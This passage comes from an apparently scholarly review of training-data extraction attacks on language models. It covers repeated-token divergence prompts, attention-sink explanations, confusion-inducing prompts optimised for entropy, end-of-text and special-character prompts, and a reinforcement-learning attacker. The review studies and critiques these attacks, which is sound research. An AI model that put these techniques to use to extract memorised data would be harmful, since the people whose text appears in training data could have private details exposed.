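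where q(yᵢ) is the probability that the model gives to token i after reading the tokens before it. If the model gives every token a probability of 0.2, the perplexity is 5, as though it had to choose each time among five equally likely tokens. Memorised text has a perplexity close to 1.

A string of zeros also has low perplexity, because it is easy to continue. The test therefore divides perplexity by a score from zlib, an ordinary file-compression program. Zlib contains no information about web pages or email signatures, but it can compress repetitive text into very little space.

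score = perplexity under the model / entropy under zlib

Suppose a string of zeros has a perplexity of 1.1 and a zlib score of 0.5, a memorised email signature has 1.2 and 6, and an invented book review has 5 and 6. Their ratios of perplexity to zlib score are 2.2, 0.2 and 0.83. The signature has the lowest ratio because the model predicts it easily but zlib compresses it poorly.

The researchers' figures don't support their claim that the test identifies memorised text with high precision, where precision is the share of selected outputs that really are memorised. At the strictest setting, precision was just above 30% by manual search, or 15% by exact matching against the collection. Of all 494 outputs, 150 (30%) were on the web and 70 (14%) were in the collection, so an attacker who picked outputs at random would have done about as well. At looser settings, precision stayed about the same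 and then fell.

The test also depends on token probabilities, which OpenAI did not publish for gpt-3.5-turbo. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) offers a method that uses only the model's outputs. The tester gives the model the beginning of a document, asks for several completions and measures how closely they resemble the true ending. This works well for checking whether a model trained on a particular document, but it is less useful for a divergence attack, in which the attacker has many outputs and no document to compare them with.

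### Near-copies

An exact-match rule can miss a copy because of one changed word. If a model reproduces a 60-token passage but gets one token in the middle wrong, the longest exact run is about 30 tokens, so the passage doesn't count under a rule that requires a longer run.

Ko and colleagues therefore counted near-copies too. They used *Infini-gram* (2024), a search engine that applies suffix arrays to the public datasets Dolma, RedPajama, The Pile and C4. On average, it takes less than 20 milliseconds to count how often a phrase occurs in RedPajama's 1.4 trillion tokens. A later version, *Infini-gram mini* (2025), uses an index less than half the size of the text but takes seconds rather than milliseconds to retrieve a document. It supports only exact searches, so finding near-copies requires a second step.

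The researchers lined up each output with the documents that Infini-gram had found. They located the longest run of text that the output shared with a document, then extended it in both directions until it contained 5 or 10 mismatched tokens. An output counted if the extended run was at least 50 tokens long.

One of their examples is a passage about the founding of the National Hockey League. The model's version closely follows the training text, but adds "Canada" after "Quebec" and leaves out the town where an earlier hockey association began. The longest run the two have in common is about 20 words, or roughly 30 tokens. Under the 2023 rule this is not a match, but with 10 mismatches allowed it is. (The paper prints the 20-word run as a verbatim match of 50 tokens, which it can't be if the printed excerpt is complete. Some of its verbatim counts may therefore be too high.)

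Allowing mismatches can greatly change a result. In one attack on Llama 3-Instruct 70B, an aligned model, 6.0% of outputs contained a verbatim match, and 17.2% contained a match with up to 5 mismatches. The increase was much smaller for the base model Llama 2 70B, from 22.2% to 25.4%. *Gemma* (2024), Google's report on a family of open models, found roughly 50% more memorised text when it allowed 10% of the text to differ than when it required exact matches. In the discoverability test that Nasr and colleagues ran on ChatGPT, allowing small errors would have raised the success rate from 3.5% to about 7.5%. Comparing two studies therefore means little unless both allowed the same number of errors.

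A looser rule also accepts more trivial matches, so Ko and colleagues added a diversity filter. It divides the number of different tokens in a match by the total number of tokens and discards anything below 0.1. Fifty repetitions of "poem" score 0.02 and are discarded, while a five-token phrase repeated ten times scores 0.1 and stays in. The filter doesn't remove standard wording such as a cookie notice, because it contains as many different words as any other paragraph.

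### Does boilerplate count as a leak?

Much of the text that passes these tests is boilerplate. Google's testers found that the memorised text in their diverged outputs was often standard code or web content. Printing a cookie notice that appears on a million websites harms nobody's privacy, so it seems odd to count it as a leak alongside a private address.

In one of Ko and colleagues' examples, the model wrote a page from a software download site, with an app's name, the date of its last update and its file size. The surrounding instructions to click the green download button and scan the file for viruses match the page for a different app word for word, presumably because the site uses the same wording for every app. The match shows that the model memorised the site's template. Only the name, date and size could reveal anything new, and the match doesn't show whether they are real or invented.

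Boilerplate is also more likely than rare text to be extracted and matched in these tests. Nasr and colleagues found that text with more copies in the training data is easier to extract, and such text is also more likely to be in the reference collection. A private letter that appeared once in the training data is less likely to be extracted, and if it is, the search is less likely to find a match, so the share of output that matches the web is a poor measure of harm.

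Boilerplate is still training data, and alignment training was meant to prevent a model from printing it after a divergence prompt. The same prompts that produced licences and country lists from ChatGPT also produced email signatures and phone numbers. A tester who discarded boilerplate before counting might miss early signs of a failure that could expose more sensitive data.

Researchers could answer most of the objection by reporting how many times each leaked string occurs in the reference collection, which Infini-gram can already count quickly. A string that occurs 40,000 times is almost certainly boilerplate, while one that occurs once may be somebody's letter. Counting personal details separately also helps, but the software that detects them makes mistakes. Google's tool ignores a detail's context, and *Gemini 2.5* warns that it produces many false positives. Such a tool could flag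 a company's switchboard number in a website footer as a private phone number.

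## Why long repetition disrupts a model

Repeating a word should be easy for a language model. According to earlier work cited in *Repetitions are not all alike* (2025), each copy makes another more likely, which is why models have difficulty breaking out of loops.

A very long run of one word can have the opposite effect. The researchers who found the attack on ChatGPT measured this effect but could not explain it.

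### How the probability of repeating falls

OpenAI published token probabilities for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, so Nasr and colleagues could measure how likely the model was to write a word again after a given number of repeats. They took medians over 40 words. For single-token words, the probability fell rapidly after about 250 repeats, from 90% to below 0.1%, but for words of two or three tokens it stayed above 99% even after several thousand repeats.

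Each of these probabilities applies to a single step. A model that stayed at 90% would write about nine more copies on average before it stopped, and one that stayed at 99% would write about 99. At 0.1%, the next token is almost certain to be a different one.

Neither length nor monotony can fully explain why single-token words cause divergence much more often than multi-token words. A three-token word repeated 1,000 times takes up more space than a one-token word repeated 250 times, and the task is just as monotonous. The instruction to repeat forever isn't essential, since the researchers also saw divergence when the prompt itself contained the copies. Researchers later found multi-token repeats that caused divergence too, but any explanation still has to account for the large difference between single-token and multi-token words.

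### The document-boundary hypothesis

Nasr and colleagues suspected that repetition imitates the end of a document. During training, developers pack several documents into one long example and put a special token between them. The text after this token is unrelated to the text before it, so the model learns to ignore the earlier text when predicting what comes next. A user who could insert the token into a conversation might make the model disregard its instructions and start a new document. OpenAI prevents users from inserting it, but a long run of one word might have a similar effect.

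The researchers looked for signs of this in LLaMA 7B, which has a beginning-of-sequence token that serves the same purpose. They gave the model one token repeated many times and compared the query, a vector the model computes at each position, with the query at the beginning-of-sequence token. The two quickly became more alike as the repeats continued. Ordinary text generated by the model showed no such trend.

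This evidence is only suggestive. Similar queries don't guarantee similar predictions, because a model does not predict the next token directly from its queries. The comparison also doesn't explain why repetition should make a token resemble the start of a text. Later researchers proposed an explanation based on how attention works.

### Attention and the first token

Models such as LLaMA are transformers. A transformer represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers, and revises that vector in a series of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from other tokens, and an MLP, which processes each token separately. The MLP consists of thousands of neurons, each of which responds to a particular pattern in the vector and adds something to it. After the last layer, the vector of the most recent token determines the probabilities for the next token.

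In the attention part, the model computes a query, a key and a value for every token. To update token i, it compares that token's query with the key of each token j, which gives a score:

sᵢⱼ = (qᵢ · kⱼ) / √d

where d is the number of entries in each query and key. A function called softmax turns the scores into weights:

aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / [exp(sᵢ₁) + exp(sᵢ₂) + … + exp(sᵢᵢ)]

The result is the weighted average of the values, aᵢ₁v₁ + aᵢ₂v₂ + … + aᵢᵢvᵢ. If three tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0, their weights are about 67%, 24% and 9%. Each layer does this calculation many times in parallel, in units called attention heads.

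The weights always add up to 1, so a head can't give zero attention to everything. The sum stops at token i, because the model must not use later tokens to predict earlier ones. The first token in a text can therefore attend only to itself, so its weight is exactly 1 whatever its score.

### Attention sinks

In most trained transformers, the first token is an attention sink, meaning that it receives far more attention than its content warrants. This token is often the beginning-of-sequence token, which has no content. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) cites a measurement of a 15-billion-parameter model in which the first token received an average of 46.7% of all attention across the layers, and 83% in one layer.

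The usual explanation is that a head's attention weights must add up to 1 even when no earlier token is relevant. The first token is a convenient place for the surplus because every later token can attend to it, as *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) points out. Its value vector is also unusually small, according to *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2024), so attention to it adds little to the result. A head can thus do almost nothing when it has nothing useful to do. Models depend on this arrangement and stop producing fluent output if they lose their first few tokens from memory during a long text.

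Gu and colleagues trained small models, with up to a billion parameters, using a form of attention whose weights need not add up to 1, and no sinks appeared. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) disputes that softmax causes sinks. It argues that they result from an earlier change in the first token's vector, which becomes very large and points in nearly the same direction whatever the text. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) found the two closely linked in Llama 2, where the first token's vector grows sharply at the same layer as the sink appears. For divergence, what triggers a sink matters more than why models acquire sinks in training. In Llama 2, the vector grows before it attracts heavy attention, but this order does not hold for every model.

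Alignment training hardly affects attention sinks. Gu and colleagues counted a head as having a sink if the first token received more than 30% of its attention on average. By that measure, 92.5% of the heads in the base version of Llama 2 7B had a sink, compared with 92.9% in the chat version. A weakness in this mechanism would therefore carry over from a base model to the chat model built on it.

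### How a repeated token gets marked as the first

In *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) traced the sink in Llama 2 7B to two steps and found that repetition triggers both.

The first attention layer marks the first token. In this layer, a token's query and its own key are nearly perpendicular, so the token gives itself a low attention score and attends mostly to other tokens. The first token can attend only to itself, so its output is unlike that of any later token in ordinary text. The activity of a single neuron can separate first tokens from the rest perfectly. Shortly afterwards, one or two "sink neurons" respond to the mark and add very large values to the token's vector, and the token then attracts attention in later layers.

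The marking step fails on a long run of "poem". Each copy still attends mainly to other tokens, but nearly all of those are also "poem" and have the same value. Averaging identical values gives that same value, whatever the weights, so the result is almost the same as for a single "poem" at the start of a text. The sink neurons therefore respond as they would to a real first token, and the copies receive the heavy attention that normally goes to the beginning of the text.

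The researchers checked whether the sink neurons were responsible by setting their output to zero and giving Llama 2 long runs of each of six tokens. The vectors of both the beginning-of-sequence token and the repeated tokens became much smaller, which is good evidence that the same neurons enlarge both. However, three of the six tokens ("Another", "bit" and "dust") do not create sinks in Llama 2 when repeated, so the test provides little information about those.

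The researchers found sink neurons in four models, though the number of repeats needed to create a sink varied widely:

| Model | Repeats needed | Sink neurons |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 450 | 1 |
| Llama 2 7B | 1,000 | 2 |
| Mistral 7B (instruction-tuned) | 1,200 | 2 |
| Llama 3 8B (instruction-tuned) | 4,000 | 2 |

These are the numbers of repetitions at which a sink formed, and the model may have diverged at different ones. If sinks cause divergence, the models and words that need more repetitions to form a sink should also need more to diverge. Yona and colleagues don't report that comparison.

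### Independent tests of the marking step

Gu and colleagues had already tested several models on repeated tokens, and their result at first seems to contradict this account. In the base version of Llama 3 8B, 99% of heads had a sink on the first token for ordinary text, 91% for random tokens, and 0% for one token repeated. *Attention Needs to Focus* (2026) also reports that the sink pattern changes significantly when tokens are repeated.

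Gu and colleagues show why the sink seems to vanish. If the whole input is one repeated token and the model encodes position only when it compares queries with keys, every copy has exactly the same vector at every layer, the oversized vector of a first token. Attention then spreads across dozens of copies, so the first token no longer receives enough to count as a sink by the 30% measure.

By contrast, GPT2-XL, an older OpenAI model, kept a sink on the first token in 62% of heads even when the input was one repeated token. GPT2-XL adds to each token a learned vector for its position, so the first "poem" and the second differ from the start. When the researchers swapped the first position's vector with the fifth's, most of the sink moved to the fifth token.

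That exception may matter for ChatGPT. Gu and colleagues note that GPT-3, the predecessor of the GPT-3.5 models, also used learned position vectors. OpenAI has not published the design of gpt-3.5-turbo, but if that model kept learned position vectors, its first token would have remained distinguishable from later repeats. The best-supported explanation of divergence would then fit the open models better than gpt-3.5-turbo, the model that leaked training data.

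Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*, tested the marking step more directly. They took ordinary text and forced the 16th token to attend only to itself, as a first token must. The share of heads with a sink on that token rose from under 1% to 84% in Llama 2 7B. It also rose in the four other models they tested, though only from 4% to 15% in Mistral 7B. Changing the position information attached to the first token's key had little effect on its sink. Forcing self-attention in the first three layers alone produced at least 90% of the full effect, which fits the claim that the marking happens early. The steps after the marking can differ between models. When the researchers moved the beginning-of-sequence token to the 16th position, the oversized vector appeared before the sink in Llama 2 7B, but after it in Mistral 7B.

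They then gave the models 64 copies of one token, with or without one different token near the start. In Llama 3.2 3B, every copy had an oversized vector when the run was unbroken. When a different token interrupted the run, the copies before it still had oversized vectors, but the effect subsided after it. Two other models behaved the same way, while in Mistral 7B and Pythia 1B the effect was weaker and depended on the choice of tokens.

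This suggests a reason for the single-token condition. If a word consists of the tokens "po" and "em", each token in a long run of the word attends to a mixture of two different values, and their average matches neither. The model should therefore not mistake either token for the start of a text, however many times the word appears. Kiya and colleagues did not test alternating tokens, so this is an inference from their results.

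It also suggests why a real attack needs so many repeats. A chat prompt begins with template markers and an instruction, not with the repeated word. In the short runs that Kiya and colleagues used, one different token before the copies was enough to stop the model from treating them as a first token. To overcome this, the run has to be long enough to outweigh the tokens that came before it.

### The convergence theorem

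Yona and colleagues proved that when a sequence consists of k fixed prefix tokens followed by n copies of a token x, its last vector converges to the vector of a single x on its own as n grows without limit. The proof covers models that encode position only in the queries and keys, which excludes designs like GPT2-XL.

The reason is that the prefix loses its share of attention. If all tokens have equal scores, the prefix keeps

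k / (k + n)

of the total. With 10 prefix tokens, that is 10% after 90 repeats and 1% after 990. The remaining attention goes to copies of x, which all have the same value in the first layer.

Scores are seldom equal, and a trained model may give the instruction much higher scores than the repeated word. If the highest and lowest scores differ by at most D, the largest share that the prefix can keep is

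k·e^D / (k·e^D + n)

With D = 2, ten prefix tokens could still hold about 7% of the attention after 990 repeats. With D = 5, they could hold 60%, and it would take about 147,000 repeats to guarantee a share below 1%. The theorem guarantees that the instruction's influence eventually fades, but not that it fades within a few hundred repeats. The researchers therefore measured the effect in Llama 2. After a short prefix and 500 copies of a word, the first attention layer's output had come visibly close to its output for the word alone.

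For models with many layers, the published proof omits a step. It assumes that in each layer the last token's new vector depends only on that token's old vector. But attention also draws on the earlier copies, and the prefix still affects the first few of them. The conclusion still holds, because those few copies also lose their share of attention as the repetition gets longer.

The result builds on a similar proof by Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024). *Transformers need glasses!* compares a sequence with the same sequence plus a repeat of its last token, and proves that their final vectors become arbitrarily close as the sequence grows, provided that the influence of position fades with distance. Computers store these numbers with limited precision, so beyond some length the two vectors are identical in practice and the model has to treat the sequences alike. In Gemma 7B, the difference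 came close to the limit of precision after about 50 repeated digits. Varying the digits delayed this, and adding a comma after every third digit kept the vectors well apart.

The same paper describes failures of this kind in Gemini 1.5. When the researchers gave it a row of ones ending in a zero and asked for the last digit, it began to answer "one" when the row reached about 300 digits. When they asked it to count long rows of ones, it often answered 100, which suggests it was guessing a familiar number.

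Repeating a word forever doesn't require counting, so a model could do it even if it can't tell 300 copies of "poem" from 301. If anything, the collapse should keep the model's behaviour constant, because states it can't distinguish must lead to the same prediction. Yona and colleagues show that the model approaches the state of a text that has just begun with the word "poem". Such a text rarely continues with another "poem", which would explain why the probability of another repeat falls instead of levelling off at a high value. This explanation is close to the document-boundary hypothesis, except that the repeated word comes to resemble the first word of a new document and not the marker in front of it.

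However, *Transformers need glasses!* also reports that Gemini was much better at returning the first digit of a long row than the last, and explains that information from early tokens has more paths through the layers to the final prediction. An instruction at the start of a prompt should have the same advantage, so it may keep influencing the output for longer than a simple count of prefix tokens implies.

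### Similar tokens and a patch

A sink can form without exact repetition. Yona and colleagues found that in Llama 2, different heads in the first layer handle the marking for different groups of tokens. When an input consists of tokens from one group, the head for that group has no suitable token outside the group to attend to, so it marks them much as it would mark a first token. The researchers used such inputs to produce oversized vectors without repeating any token.

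This would be a problem for a defence that only looks for repeated words. The researchers measured the size of the vectors but did not report how often such inputs caused divergence or a leak, so it is unclear how serious the problem is. They also say that the first layer's behaviour was unique to Llama 2 among the models they studied, so the method may not work on other models.

They also wrote a patch that acts on the sink neurons. When the model processes a prompt, the patch records each neuron's value at the second token, where it is normally low, and sets the neuron to that value at every later token. This preserves the first token's sink while preventing any other token from acquiring one.

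The patch provides the most direct evidence that sinks cause divergence. Yona and colleagues report that the model goes back to repeating the word when its sink neurons are held at their normal value, which implies that the extra sinks caused the divergence. They print two examples from LLaMA 7B but give no divergence rates with and without the patch, so it is hard to know how many cases it would prevent.

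The researchers ran three models on five standard benchmarks to see whether the patch did any harm. The changes in score ranged from a loss of 1.83 points, for LLaMA 7B on a test of truthfulness, to a gain of 0.97, for Llama 2 7B on a set of exam questions. The researchers call these changes negligible. That seems fair for the two Llama models, whose scores moved in both directions. But Mistral 7B lost between 0.48 and 1.11 points on all five tests, which could be a small but real decline in performance.

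### What the account does not explain

Yona and colleagues acknowledge that not every repeated token creates a sink in Llama 2, and they conclude that other factors must be involved. This might be related to the large differences between words in the attack on ChatGPT, where "company" worked far better than "know", but nobody has shown that the words that create strong sinks are also the ones that make a model diverge.

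Other research suggests that repetition disrupts a model's predictions well before a sink could form. *When More Becomes Less* (2026) examined how the number of copies of a word in a text affects the probability that a model predicts it. The probability first rose with the number of copies and then fell, and in all but one model the average began to fall before the 30th copy. The attention that each copy received also declined, but the paper doesn't claim that this caused the fall in probability, since "co-movement is not intervention". Yona and colleagues found sinks at 450 to 4,000 copies, far more than 30, so the model's tendency to repeat may weaken for more than one reason.

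Repetition can also disrupt a model when no token is next to a copy of itself. *Repetition, Not Length* (Borodin, Kudryavtsev and colleagues, 2026) tested text-to-speech models on sentences that repeated a phrase. Each had a control of matching length in which no word occurred twice in a row. With six or more repeats, the models read 18.2% of the repetitive texts exactly right, compared with 94.3% of the controls. About half of the failure remained when the researchers spaced the repeats so that no word was next to itself. The marking of identical tokens can't easily account for that half, though speech models may fail for reasons specific to them.

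*Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (2026) reports a related weakness in three leading language models. The researchers built inputs by repeating a block of 4 to 10 tokens up to a length of 1,000 tokens, then changed some tokens at random. The models copied the input less accurately when more of the exact repetition remained. The paper suggests that current models have trouble keeping their place in repetitive text, and it proposes a new way of encoding position to fix this. Losing its place could plausibly cause a model to make copying errors, but it would not make the model stop repeating the word "poem", because every next word is the same regardless of position.

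Newer designs could provide a better test of the sink account. Kiya and colleagues cite Alibaba's Qwen3-Next and OpenAI's gpt-oss as examples of a growing effort to reduce sinks and oversized vectors. If sinks are the main cause of divergence, models with weaker sinks should repeat a word for longer than comparable models with stronger ones.

### From divergence to leaked text

Even if sinks fully explained why a model stops repeating, they would not explain why it then prints its training data. Yona and colleagues list this gap as a limitation of their work and say the mechanism remains unclear.

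Their example of a leak is weak. They prompted Pythia 12B, an open model with public training data, with one short word repeated many times, and it wrote a few sentences about how 3D printing works. They matched these to a beginner's guide in the training data that explains the same steps in different words. The two texts share no run of anywhere near 50 tokens, and the model could have learned the basics of 3D printing from many pages. The example shows that Pythia diverged, but not that it reproduced a memorised text.

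The document-boundary hypothesis offers a partial explanation. A model that behaves as if a new document had begun no longer has a user's request to answer, so it may fall back on imitating web pages, as a base model does. The proportion of memorised text in that output would then depend on how much the model had memorised. Nasr and colleagues speculate that OpenAI trained ChatGPT on the same data many times over, and they found that training test models for more passes over the data made that data easier to extract. OpenAI has not confirmed how it trained the model.

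This explanation does not easily account for LLaMA 7B. In the baseline test with snippets of Wikipedia, 0.29% of its output tokens were in verbatim matches, so it could reproduce memorised text. Yet it emitted no training data when it diverged. If divergence simply returned a model to the behaviour of a base model, LLaMA should have leaked at roughly its usual rate. Either the researchers examined too little diverged text to catch a leak, or memorised text appears only under some further condition. One candidate is the rise in token-level entropy that Ko and colleagues observed before leaks.

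## Prompts that confuse a model without repetition

Repeated-word prompts make many models diverge, but the diverged text is rarely memorised. Ko and colleagues looked for what distinguished the few outputs containing training data from the rest, and found that the model became very uncertain about its next token shortly before a leak. They then designed prompts without repetition to produce that uncertainty directly.

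### Measuring uncertainty

Token-level entropy measures how widely the model's probabilities for the next token are spread:

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + … + p_V log₂ p_V)

where V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. Entropy in this form is measured in bits.

Suppose that, after the prompt "The Lord is my", a model gives "shepherd" a probability of 97% and three other tokens 1% each. The entropy is 0.97 × 0.044 + 3 × 0.01 × 6.64, or about 0.24 bits. If the prompt is "My neighbour's favourite is" and the model gives a hundred different tokens 1% each, each token contributes 0.01 × 6.64, so the entropy is 6.64 bits. An entropy of H bits is equivalent to a choice among 2^H equally likely tokens. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so the entropy of its next-token distribution can't exceed about 15 bits.

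Entropy is related to perplexity, but it depends only on the model's prediction, while perplexity also depends on which token actually came next.

### The rise before a leak

The first evidence came when Ko and colleagues gave Llama 2 70B a set of 500 repeated-token prompts, 78% of which caused divergence. They plotted the entropy at each token for three of the outputs. In one, the model kept repeating "dictionary" as instructed. In another, it stopped repeating "Debug" and wrote nothing meaningful. In the third, where the prompt repeated a currency symbol, the model produced a run of high-entropy tokens and then recited Psalm 23. They report that entropy sometimes rose in the other kinds of output too, but not as high or for as long.

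The researchers conclude that sustained high entropy does not guarantee a leak, but that this kind of leak seems not to happen without it. The second claim needs many leaks to support it, and repetition produced very few. When the researchers compared different attacks, repeated-token prompts produced a verbatim match in one of 500 outputs (0.2%) from Llama 2 70B. They produced none in LLaMA 65B or OLMo 7B, an open model whose training data is public. If the entropy analysis used the same outputs, its pattern for repetition is based on one leaked psalm.

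An appendix gives average entropies for two other attacks. One used random tokens as prompts, and the other used Wikipedia snippets to prompt aligned models that the researchers had first fine-tuned on web text. They averaged the entropy over the five tokens before the memorised passage if the output contained one, and over the first five tokens otherwise.

| Attack | Before a memorised passage | Outputs without one |
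|---|---|---|
| Random tokens | 6.64 bits (like 100 equally likely tokens) | 6.10 bits (like 69) |
| Wikipedia snippets after fine-tuning | 7.21 bits (like 148) | 3.81 bits (like 14) |

The averages point in the expected direction, but the appendix doesn't state how many leaks they cover or which models produced them. In the main experiments, the fine-tuning attack produced only 13 verbatim leaks across three aligned models, so its average is probably based on few cases. The two columns also compare different positions in the text. And an average can't show that high entropy is necessary, because several of the leaks could still have begun with low entropy. To test the claim, the researchers would have to report the entropy before each leak.

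The gap is small for random tokens, and the model was very uncertain even when it began outputs that contained no leaks. This fits the researchers' warning that high entropy is not sufficient.

A more ordinary explanation is that the rise in entropy might show only that a new text is starting. A model that has stopped one text and not yet settled on another has thousands of plausible ways to begin, so its entropy will be high whatever it writes next. Once a memorised passage is under way, the model must be nearly certain of each token, so entropy has to fall. The researchers found a weaker rise before meaningless text, which is evidence against this explanation, although such text might not count as the start of a new document.

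Ko and colleagues limit their claim to untargeted extraction, in which the attacker doesn't know what the model has memorised. The claim can't apply to leaks in general, because when a tester gives a model the true beginning of a passage it has memorised well, the model predicts the rest with high confidence from the first token.

### Searching for a confusing prompt

If uncertainty leads to leaks, an attacker could look for prompts that make the model as uncertain as possible. Ko and colleagues call this a confusion-inducing attack. They score a candidate prompt by the average entropy of the model's predictions across the prompt's tokens. A high score means that at almost every point in the prompt, the model's predictions are spread over many possible next tokens.

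A program then repeatedly tries replacing individual tokens in the prompt and keeps the replacements that raise the score. To find promising replacements, it calculates how the score responds to small changes in the input, which requires access to the model's weights. Other researchers developed this search method for jailbreaking, where it looks for a prompt that makes the model begin a particular forbidden answer. Ko and colleagues set no target answer, so the attacker doesn't need to know any of the training data but also can't choose what the model outputs.

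The score measures uncertainty while the model reads the prompt, not while it writes. The researchers also tried a version that considered only the model's first prediction after the prompt. If a sustained state of confusion matters, this version should do worse. It produced fewer verbatim leaks on Llama 2 70B (18.4% of outputs against 22.2%) and OLMo 7B (2.4% against 6.0%), but about the same number on LLaMA 65B (16.4% against 16.0%). (At least one of its figures for near-copies must be wrong. On Llama 2 70B, the paper gives a lower rate with ten mismatches allowed than with five, but every match with five or fewer mismatches also satisfies the looser rule.)

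### Results on base models

The researchers collected 500 outputs for each attack and counted how many contained a verbatim match. The table gives the results for three base models.

| Prompt | LLaMA 65B | Llama 2 70B | OLMo 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One token repeated | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| End-of-text token repeated | 1.0% | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| Short snippets of Wikipedia | 7.0% | 8.6% | 1.4% |
| Random tokens | 7.4% | 10.8% | 1.2% |
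| Confusion-inducing prompts | 16.0% | 22.2% | 6.0% |

Much of the improvement over repetition comes without any search. On Llama 2 70B, random tokens led to leaks in 54 outputs, compared with one for repetition, and the search raised the number to 111. The search made a proportionally bigger difference on OLMo 7B, where the number rose from 6 to 30.

Random tokens had about the same success rate as snippets of Wikipedia on all three models. A snippet of a few tokens may give the model too little context, so that it behaves much as it does after noise. The snippets may still affect what the model prints. The researchers criticise them for steering it towards public text, which reveals little about more sensitive material.

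Ko and colleagues attribute the lower rates for OLMo 7B to its smaller size, since small models generally memorise less. That is plausible, but OLMo also has a different developer and training data. Gaps in the search probably don't explain the lower rates, because their search engine covers OLMo's training data, which is public. The search is more likely to have missed leaks from the LLaMA models, because Meta has not disclosed exactly what it trained them on.

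These percentages are shares of outputs, so they can't be compared with the 3% reported for ChatGPT, which is a share of tokens. An output with one matching paragraph counts the same as one that reproduces a whole article. The researchers also set a minimum output length, which prevented the models from stopping early.

Most of the leaked text the researchers print is public and formulaic. One output reproduces several hundred words of an encyclopaedia article about the 2010 World Cup. Another is a market study of demand for frozen yogurt across 12,600 American cities, which matches a study of truck trailers almost word for word apart from the product. A third is a welcome letter to parents at the start of a school year, which omits the head teacher's name that begins the original. None of the seven examples contains a private person's contact details. The researchers suggest that text with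 a regular structure is easier to memorise, though such text is also likely to have many near-copies in the training data.

### A missing control

Ko and colleagues don't report how often the same models print memorised text with no prompt, which would help show how much confusion contributes. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, measured this for three other base models with public training data. They gave each model only the token that marks the start of a document, collected 10,000 outputs, and searched the full training data for matches.

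In the largest of these models, OLMo 3 32B, 41.4% of outputs contained a match of at least 50 tokens. The lowest figure was 1.9%, for the Danish model DFM Decoder, but that search covered only its English training data. Without a prompt, this model mostly writes Danish, and 11% of the same outputs matched its Danish data.

Everyday sentences, by contrast, produced long matches in only 0.4% to 0.9% of outputs. Sentences chosen to resemble the training data raised this to between 1.4% and 2.8%. Even the true beginnings of training documents produced long matches in only 9.0% to 13.6% of outputs.

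A base model can leak more often with no prompt than Llama 2 70B did with prompts optimised to confuse it. The comparison is loose because the models differ in age, size and training data, and the studies used different methods to pick tokens. Barmina and colleagues used sampling, while Ko and colleagues used greedy decoding after their optimised prompts. With greedy decoding, an empty prompt would give the same output every time.

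This suggests that random tokens may work mainly because they give the model nothing it can use, so it starts a new document, and because each random string leads to a different one. If so, random tokens allow leaks more than they cause them, and the near-zero rate for repetition is the unusual result. Many of the outputs that diverged after repetition still contained repeated sentences, so the repeated word may have kept influencing the model after it left the task.

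The entropy account can also explain these results. Any document could follow a lone start marker, so the model's uncertainty about the next token is very high. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need prompts that make sense but have many plausible next tokens, such as "My neighbour's favourite is". If high entropy is what matters, these prompts should make the model leak more training data than equally sensible prompts with a predictable continuation. Neither study included this test.

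Most of the text Barmina and colleagues found was boilerplate, as in the earlier studies. For OLMo 3, 72 of the 100 unprompted outputs they inspected were coding exercises or other code.

The attention-sink explanation of divergence may not account for leaks after random tokens. In Gu and colleagues' tests, random tokens left most of Llama 3 8B's sinks on the first token. If Llama 2 70B behaves similarly, a leak doesn't require repeated tokens to become extra sinks, though those sinks could still explain why a model stops repeating a word.

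### End-of-text tokens and special characters

Before this study, researchers had tried other unusual prompts, including a run of end-of-text tokens, the markers that separate documents in training. If repetition works by imitating the end of a document, repeating the real marker should work better.

*LeakAgent* (Nie, Wang and colleagues, 2024), first titled *PrivAgent*, compared a run of end-of-text tokens with the repeated word "poem" on an OLMo model, using 20,000 queries for each type of prompt. The end-of-text tokens produced a match with the training data in 0.1% of queries, or 20 in total, and repeating "poem" did so in 0.04%, or 8. Ko and colleagues later found similarly low rates on OLMo 7B. They credit the end-of-text prompt to *LeakAgent*, which in turn credits earlier work.

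By contrast, a single end-of-text token led to long matches in 41.4% of OLMo 3's outputs when Barmina and colleagues used it as their start marker. OLMo 3's developers also separate training documents with this token. The models and tests differ, but one marker would plausibly work much better than many because a single marker comes before every new document in training, whereas a long row of them is as unusual as a page of the word "poem" repeated.

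Nie and colleagues had more success with prompts written by a second language model. They trained this attacker by reinforcement learning, rewarding it when the target's output resembled text from the training data. This requires a searchable copy of the training data but not the target's weights. The attacker got a match in 5.9% of its queries. Ko and colleagues later reached 6.0% on OLMo 7B with an attack that needs the weights but no training data.

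The 5.9% also measures successful queries, not different passages. The attacker may have obtained the same passages many times, because its second stage of training concentrates on extracting as much as possible from samples it has already selected. The researchers wanted it to write natural-sounding prompts, but it often produced random combinations of tokens, which fits the later finding that meaningless input can work better than a repeated word.

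A third approach uses punctuation and other symbols. In *Special Characters Attack* (2024), Bai and colleagues report that certain special characters, alone or combined with English letters, extract more training data than simple repeated tokens. They counted many outputs that read like meaningful text but confirmed far fewer as leaks.

Their prompts still contain some repetition, since the most successful kinds repeat the same or similar characters. Their results are also somewhat at odds with the later claim about entropy. The model's predictions were concentrated on fewer tokens after special characters than after random input, which suggests lower entropy. If special characters are the better trigger, greater uncertainty does not always mean more leaks. There are too few confirmed cases to settle the question.

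More recent work has used high entropy for defence. *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (2026) describes a method for removing memorised content from a model. It selects existing prompts for which the model is uncertain about the first token of its answer and a trusted collection of documents contains little supporting evidence. It then looks for unsupported claims in the answers, traces them to parts of the MLP layers, and suppresses those parts. The method treats invented claims as a sign of hidden memorised text, which is a much broader idea of memorisation than a verbatim match. Success at removing such claims therefore would not show that high entropy comes before a leak.

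### Aligned models and mismatched answers

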